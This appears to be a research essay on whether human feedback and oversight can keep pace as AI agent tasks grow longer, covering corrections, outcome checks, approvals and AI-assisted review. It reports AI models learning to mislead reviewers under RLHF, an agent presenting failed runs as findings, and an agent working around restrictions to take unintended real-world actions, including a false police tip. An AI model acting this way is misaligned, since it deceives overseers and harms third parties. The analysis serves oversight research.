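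Judging an attempt can be faster than making one. If a reviewer needs 10% of the task time, 1,000 reviews take 2,700 hours, or 1.5 years of work. If task length grows tenfold a year, the same number of reviews takes 27,000 hours a year later. Feedback that is ten times faster therefore gains only one year, and feedback that is a hundred times faster gains two. Even 10% may be optimistic, since reviewers of the 12-minute *AgentHorizon* recordings needed 1.7 hours for a first review.

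The amount of agent work is growing too. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents do three days' work for every day its human researchers work. If reviewing takes 10% of task time, checking all of this would take 30% of each researcher's day, and at ten days of agent work per human day, it would take the whole day.

The 27-hour figure is uncertain because the human times in METR's new set of tasks are mostly estimates, as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) points out. METR's analysis of its older tasks, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), found that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move horizons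 by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If the 27-hour figure is off by up to a factor of 2.3, the 1,000 demonstrations could take anywhere from 12,000 to 62,000 hours. At tenfold growth a year, however, that factor is only about four months of progress.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that a tenfold increase in task length added much less difficulty for AI models when it went from 3 minutes to 30 than when it went from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

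A 50% success rate is also too low for unsupervised work. In METR's analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only a little over an hour at 80%. Horizons may be shorter still on everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that estimates based on METR's data are 33 times the 80% horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the 80% horizon inside Google. Faisal gives the companies' own horizons as about 16 and 9 minutes. The comparison is indirect because Naam converted scores on a general capability index into METR's units. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible. Even if Naam is right about the gap, models still attempt long tasks, and people have to check more of those attempts.

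### Four questions for each kind of feedback

Whether supervisors have time to give feedback on a longer task depends on how many labels it requires and how long each one takes. The feedback's usefulness also depends on whether a supervisor less able than the agent can give it, and on what happens when an action cannot be undone.

| Feedback | Labels needed as tasks get longer | Time per label | Can a weaker supervisor give it? | If an action cannot be undone |
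|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | About the same number, if the policy is no more complex | The whole task | Yes, but the learner only aims to match the supervisor | The expert acts, so training is safe |
| Corrections | In proportion to length, if one mistake always loses the same share of the reward | Reading the history, then choosing an action | Only where the supervisor knows a better action | The correction comes too late, unless the agent waits for approval |
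| Outcome rewards | Many more in the worst case, but few more if the agent already succeeds fairly often | Judging the whole result, or only computing time with an automatic check | Yes, if the supervisor can recognize success | The score comes too late |
| Step rewards | In proportion to length for each attempt | Short, if the supervisor follows the attempt from the start | Only if the supervisor can tell good steps from bad | The score comes too late |
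| Comparisons | As for outcome rewards | Judging two whole results | Yes, if the supervisor can tell which is better | The verdict comes too late |

Total human time is the number of labels multiplied by the time per label. When tasks become ten times longer, demonstrations take ten times as many hours. Corrections can take a hundred times as many if the expert reads a whole attempt to correct one step, because the number of corrections and the reading time both grow tenfold. If a mistake always loses the same amount of work, such as an hour, that loss is a smaller share of a longer task. The number of corrections then stays the same, and the total time grows only tenfold.

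For outcome rewards, the agent's success rate matters more than the length of the task. An agent working at its time horizon succeeds half the time by definition, so each pass-or-fail verdict can carry a full bit. Even longer tasks might still be usable for training. METR models the success rate on a task of length t as

1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success declines. The two horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6. At that value, an agent would still succeed 20% of the time on tasks ten times as long as its horizon, and only about one in six groups of eight attempts would contain no success. This is an extrapolation, and METR found that several other curves fit its data about as well.

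Demonstrations are the only kind of feedback in the table that does not require the learner to act. With the others, an attempt can do damage before anyone judges it, so developers prefer to train agents in a *sandbox*, a copy of the environment where the agent's actions have no outside effects. A sandbox is easy to build for a codebase but much harder to build for a negotiation with a customer.

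### The case for corrections

Corrections seem well suited to long tasks, but the argument for them depends on four premises that each become less certain as tasks get longer. The argument is that most steps in a long attempt are fine, so an expert who fixed only the bad ones would avoid most of the work of a demonstration.

Mistakes have to be recoverable, meaning that an expert who takes over immediately can repair most of the damage. Long tasks help in one respect, because they leave time for repairs. If an agent edits the wrong file in the third hour of a 27-hour task, restoring the file right away takes a minute. But if nobody notices until the twentieth hour, the agent may have built 17 hours of work on the mistake.

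Longer attempts also contain more actions that cannot be undone. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, used a language model to classify the actions of agents built on the company's models. About 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible actions were spread randomly at this rate, an 80-step attempt would have a 47% chance of containing at least one, and a 1,000-step attempt would contain about eight. A person could manage to approve those eight and leave corrections to deal with the other 992, but someone would have to identify the eight in advance.

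The expert also has to be able to judge a state without going through the steps that led to it. If the expert must read each attempt first, and reading takes a tenth as long as doing the task, one correction per attempt takes as much time as demonstrating about 0.1H + 1 steps. In the running example with μ = 0.05, corrections save time only if that number is below 20, which limits them to tasks shorter than about 190 steps. Correcting ten steps per attempt raises the limit to about 1,900, provided that ten labels from one attempt are as useful as ten from separate attempts.

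The agent could write a summary to save the expert from reading everything, but the summary can repeat a mistake in the work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave AI models some of its regular tasks. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An expert who read only the findings would have had little reason to correct the limit.

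Another premise is that the expert's advice is right in unfamiliar states. The teacher model in Hou and colleagues' experiment was less confident just after taking over from a student, and a programmer who inherits 20 hours of an agent's code may be similarly unsure. Sriraman and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, occasional random mistakes do little harm. But an expert who misunderstands how the code is organized will give the learner the same bad advice every time, and the learner will adopt it.

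Finally, the expert has to be better than the learner. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimization tasks. Suppose the agent chooses the right action in 98% of states and the expert in 95%, with independent errors. When only one of them is right, it is the agent 72% of the time. Training on every correction would then replace good actions with bad ones more than twice as often as it replaced bad actions with good ones.

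An expert who is worse than the agent on average may still be better at some things. A programmer may write slower code than the agent but know that the client will never accept a certain feature. Corrections would remain useful if experts gave them only where their own judgement is better, but it is hard to identify those cases when watching a more capable agent.

### The case for outcome rewards

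Outcome rewards require a check for success that takes few resources and that only well-done work passes. The supervisor doesn't need to be able to do the task.

Many long tasks have no obvious way to check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction, where success is hard to define and slow to confirm. METR included such work in its new tests by asking models to design AI evaluations for its staff, who found none of the designs useful.

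Progress also seems to have been fastest where checking is easy. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. This evidence is only suggestive, because AI companies have also deliberately targeted these two areas. Models also improve at tasks without automatic checks. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model was clearly below it a year earlier.

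A check saves time only if developers use it on enough attempts to make up for the time spent building it. That number of attempts stays the same as tasks get longer if building a check and reviewing an attempt by hand each take a fixed share of the task time. But if a check takes as long to build as doing the task once, building checks for 1,000 different 27-hour tasks would still take 27,000 hours, the same as demonstrating each task once. Developers can reuse those checks for later models, though, while a demonstration becomes less useful once the agent is better than the demonstrator.

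The most doubtful assumption is that passing a check means doing the task well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong graded six models by hand on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but Fable averaged 82% on the hand-graded tasks and Astra 65%. Two agents with similar automatic scores can therefore be very different to work with.

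A score of 65% also does not mean that 65% of the work is finished. In the earlier round of these tests, Hong and colleagues said they would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted it, because a person still has to find and fix each mistake. If the reviewer has to read everything to find the mistakes, an attempt that is 90% right may take nearly as long to review as one that is 65% right.

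This gap can close. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The gap also depends on more than task length. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs the company's models.

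Developers can replace a single test with a list of requirements, as Epoch did. The score then better reflects what people want, but someone has to judge every item on the list. The best automatic checks take little effort to run because they leave out judgement, and they miss a lot for the same reason.

### Supervisors weaker than the agent

An agent can sometimes outperform the supervisor that trained it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues trained GPT-4 on examples labeled by a much weaker language model, about as capable as GPT-2. They used a method that encouraged GPT-4 to trust its own confident answers rather than copy the weaker model's mistakes. GPT-4 then performed far better than its supervisor on language tasks, and almost as well as GPT-3.5.

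The likely reason is that the strong model could already do the tasks, so the labels only had to specify which one to perform. This is encouraging for people who supervise agents more capable than themselves. But the method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, which is closer to how people judge an agent. Burns and colleagues also caution that future models may be better at imitating their supervisors' errors. A strong agent may predict a person's mistakes more easily than GPT-4 predicted a small model's.

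Training a model on the judgements of a supervisor who cannot check its work can make those judgements less accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people a few minutes to judge each answer to a reading question or programming problem. Training on human feedback did not make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

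The models learned to give answers that looked right, though nobody told them to mislead anyone. This happened because an answer that looks right earns the same reward as one that is right. The reviewers in this experiment had little time and might have caught more errors if they'd had longer. But a reviewer who spends ten minutes on 27 hours of work is under much greater time pressure than they were.

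### Approvals and interruptions

People who use agents at work give feedback while the agent runs, by approving its actions or interrupting it. Most available data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By default, it asks for permission before actions such as running a command. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of these requests.

An answer that is "yes" 93% of the time carries at most 0.37 bits of information on average, and none if the user approves without reading. A high approval rate could mean that the agent rarely asks to do anything wrong or that users have stopped paying attention, and the rate alone cannot show which. Anthropic built an automatic alternative to user approval partly because it was worried about inattention.

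Experienced users require fewer approvals than new users but interrupt the agent more often. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The share of turns that users interrupted also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9%. A turn is everything the agent does between two user messages.

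In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. This resembles human-gated DAgger, which works only if someone is watching. But researchers at OpenAI often run several agent sessions at once, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Someone who divides their attention equally among four agents misses three quarters of what each one does. Users may also interrupt to add information or because they have changed their minds, so an interruption is not always a correction.

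One incident shows how long a mistake can go unnoticed. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam, but Fortune reported that they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

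Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Developers can still use a correction that arrives two months late to train the next model to avoid the mistake, but the correction can't undo the tip. An agent that made 100 attempts a day and repeated the same mistake in 1% of them would make it about 60 times before the correction arrived.

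### Does AI help make human feedback scale?

Many researchers hope that AI assistants can keep reviews short as tasks get longer. An assistant could read the record of a 27-hour attempt and point out five places where something may have gone wrong. If the reviewer needs five minutes to check each one, the review takes 25 minutes instead of 2.7 hours. A 270-hour attempt would also take 25 minutes to review if the number of doubtful places did not grow.

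This relies on problems being easier to confirm than to find, and some evidence suggests they are. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticize code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred its criticisms to human-written ones 63% of the time. It also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The model sometimes invented bugs, but people working with it invented fewer than the model did alone and caught about as many real ones.

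Another approach is to have two AI models argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The models could read a story, while the judges saw only the debate and quotations from the text. Human judges chose the right answer to questions about the story 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. A judge can therefore benefit from information that only the debaters have seen. But a claim about why a program fails can be harder to verify than a quotation from a story, because checking it may require running the program.

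The opposing view is that an assistant moves errors instead of removing them, because people stop checking work that the assistant does not flag. Suppose an assistant judges 1,000 attempts, half of them correct, with the same error rates as GPT-5.5 on the harder *AgentHorizon* cases, where it accepted 10% of wrong attempts and rejected 28% of correct ones. The assistant accepts 360 correct attempts and 50 wrong ones. If a person then reviews only the 590 it rejected, the review takes about 1,600 hours instead of 2,700, but nobody sees the 50 wrong attempts it accepted. An agent trained on these verdicts would also learn to make more mistakes of the kind that the assistant accepts.

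Claude Code's automatic alternative to permission requests has a similar problem. It uses a model to determine which actions to block, so users don't have to answer hundreds of requests. The model failed to block 17% of a small set of real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Users who approve nearly everything may well miss more, so the model could still be an improvement. But someone who believes the model catches everything will stop watching for the actions it misses.

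The two views differ mainly on whether the assistant and the agent make different mistakes. Two assistants that each miss 10% of errors independently will together miss 1%, but if they miss the same errors, they will still miss 10%. In Hong's tests, the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This gives some reason to expect that models miss the same errors they make, so an assistant built from the same model as the agent may approve the agent's mistakes.

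People can measure this problem by reviewing a random sample of what the assistant accepts. In the example above, checking 5% of the 410 accepted attempts would take about 55 hours and reveal two or three of the mistakes, enough to show that the assistant's approval isn't reliable. But people cannot rely on the assistant for these reviews, so each review still takes longer as tasks get longer.
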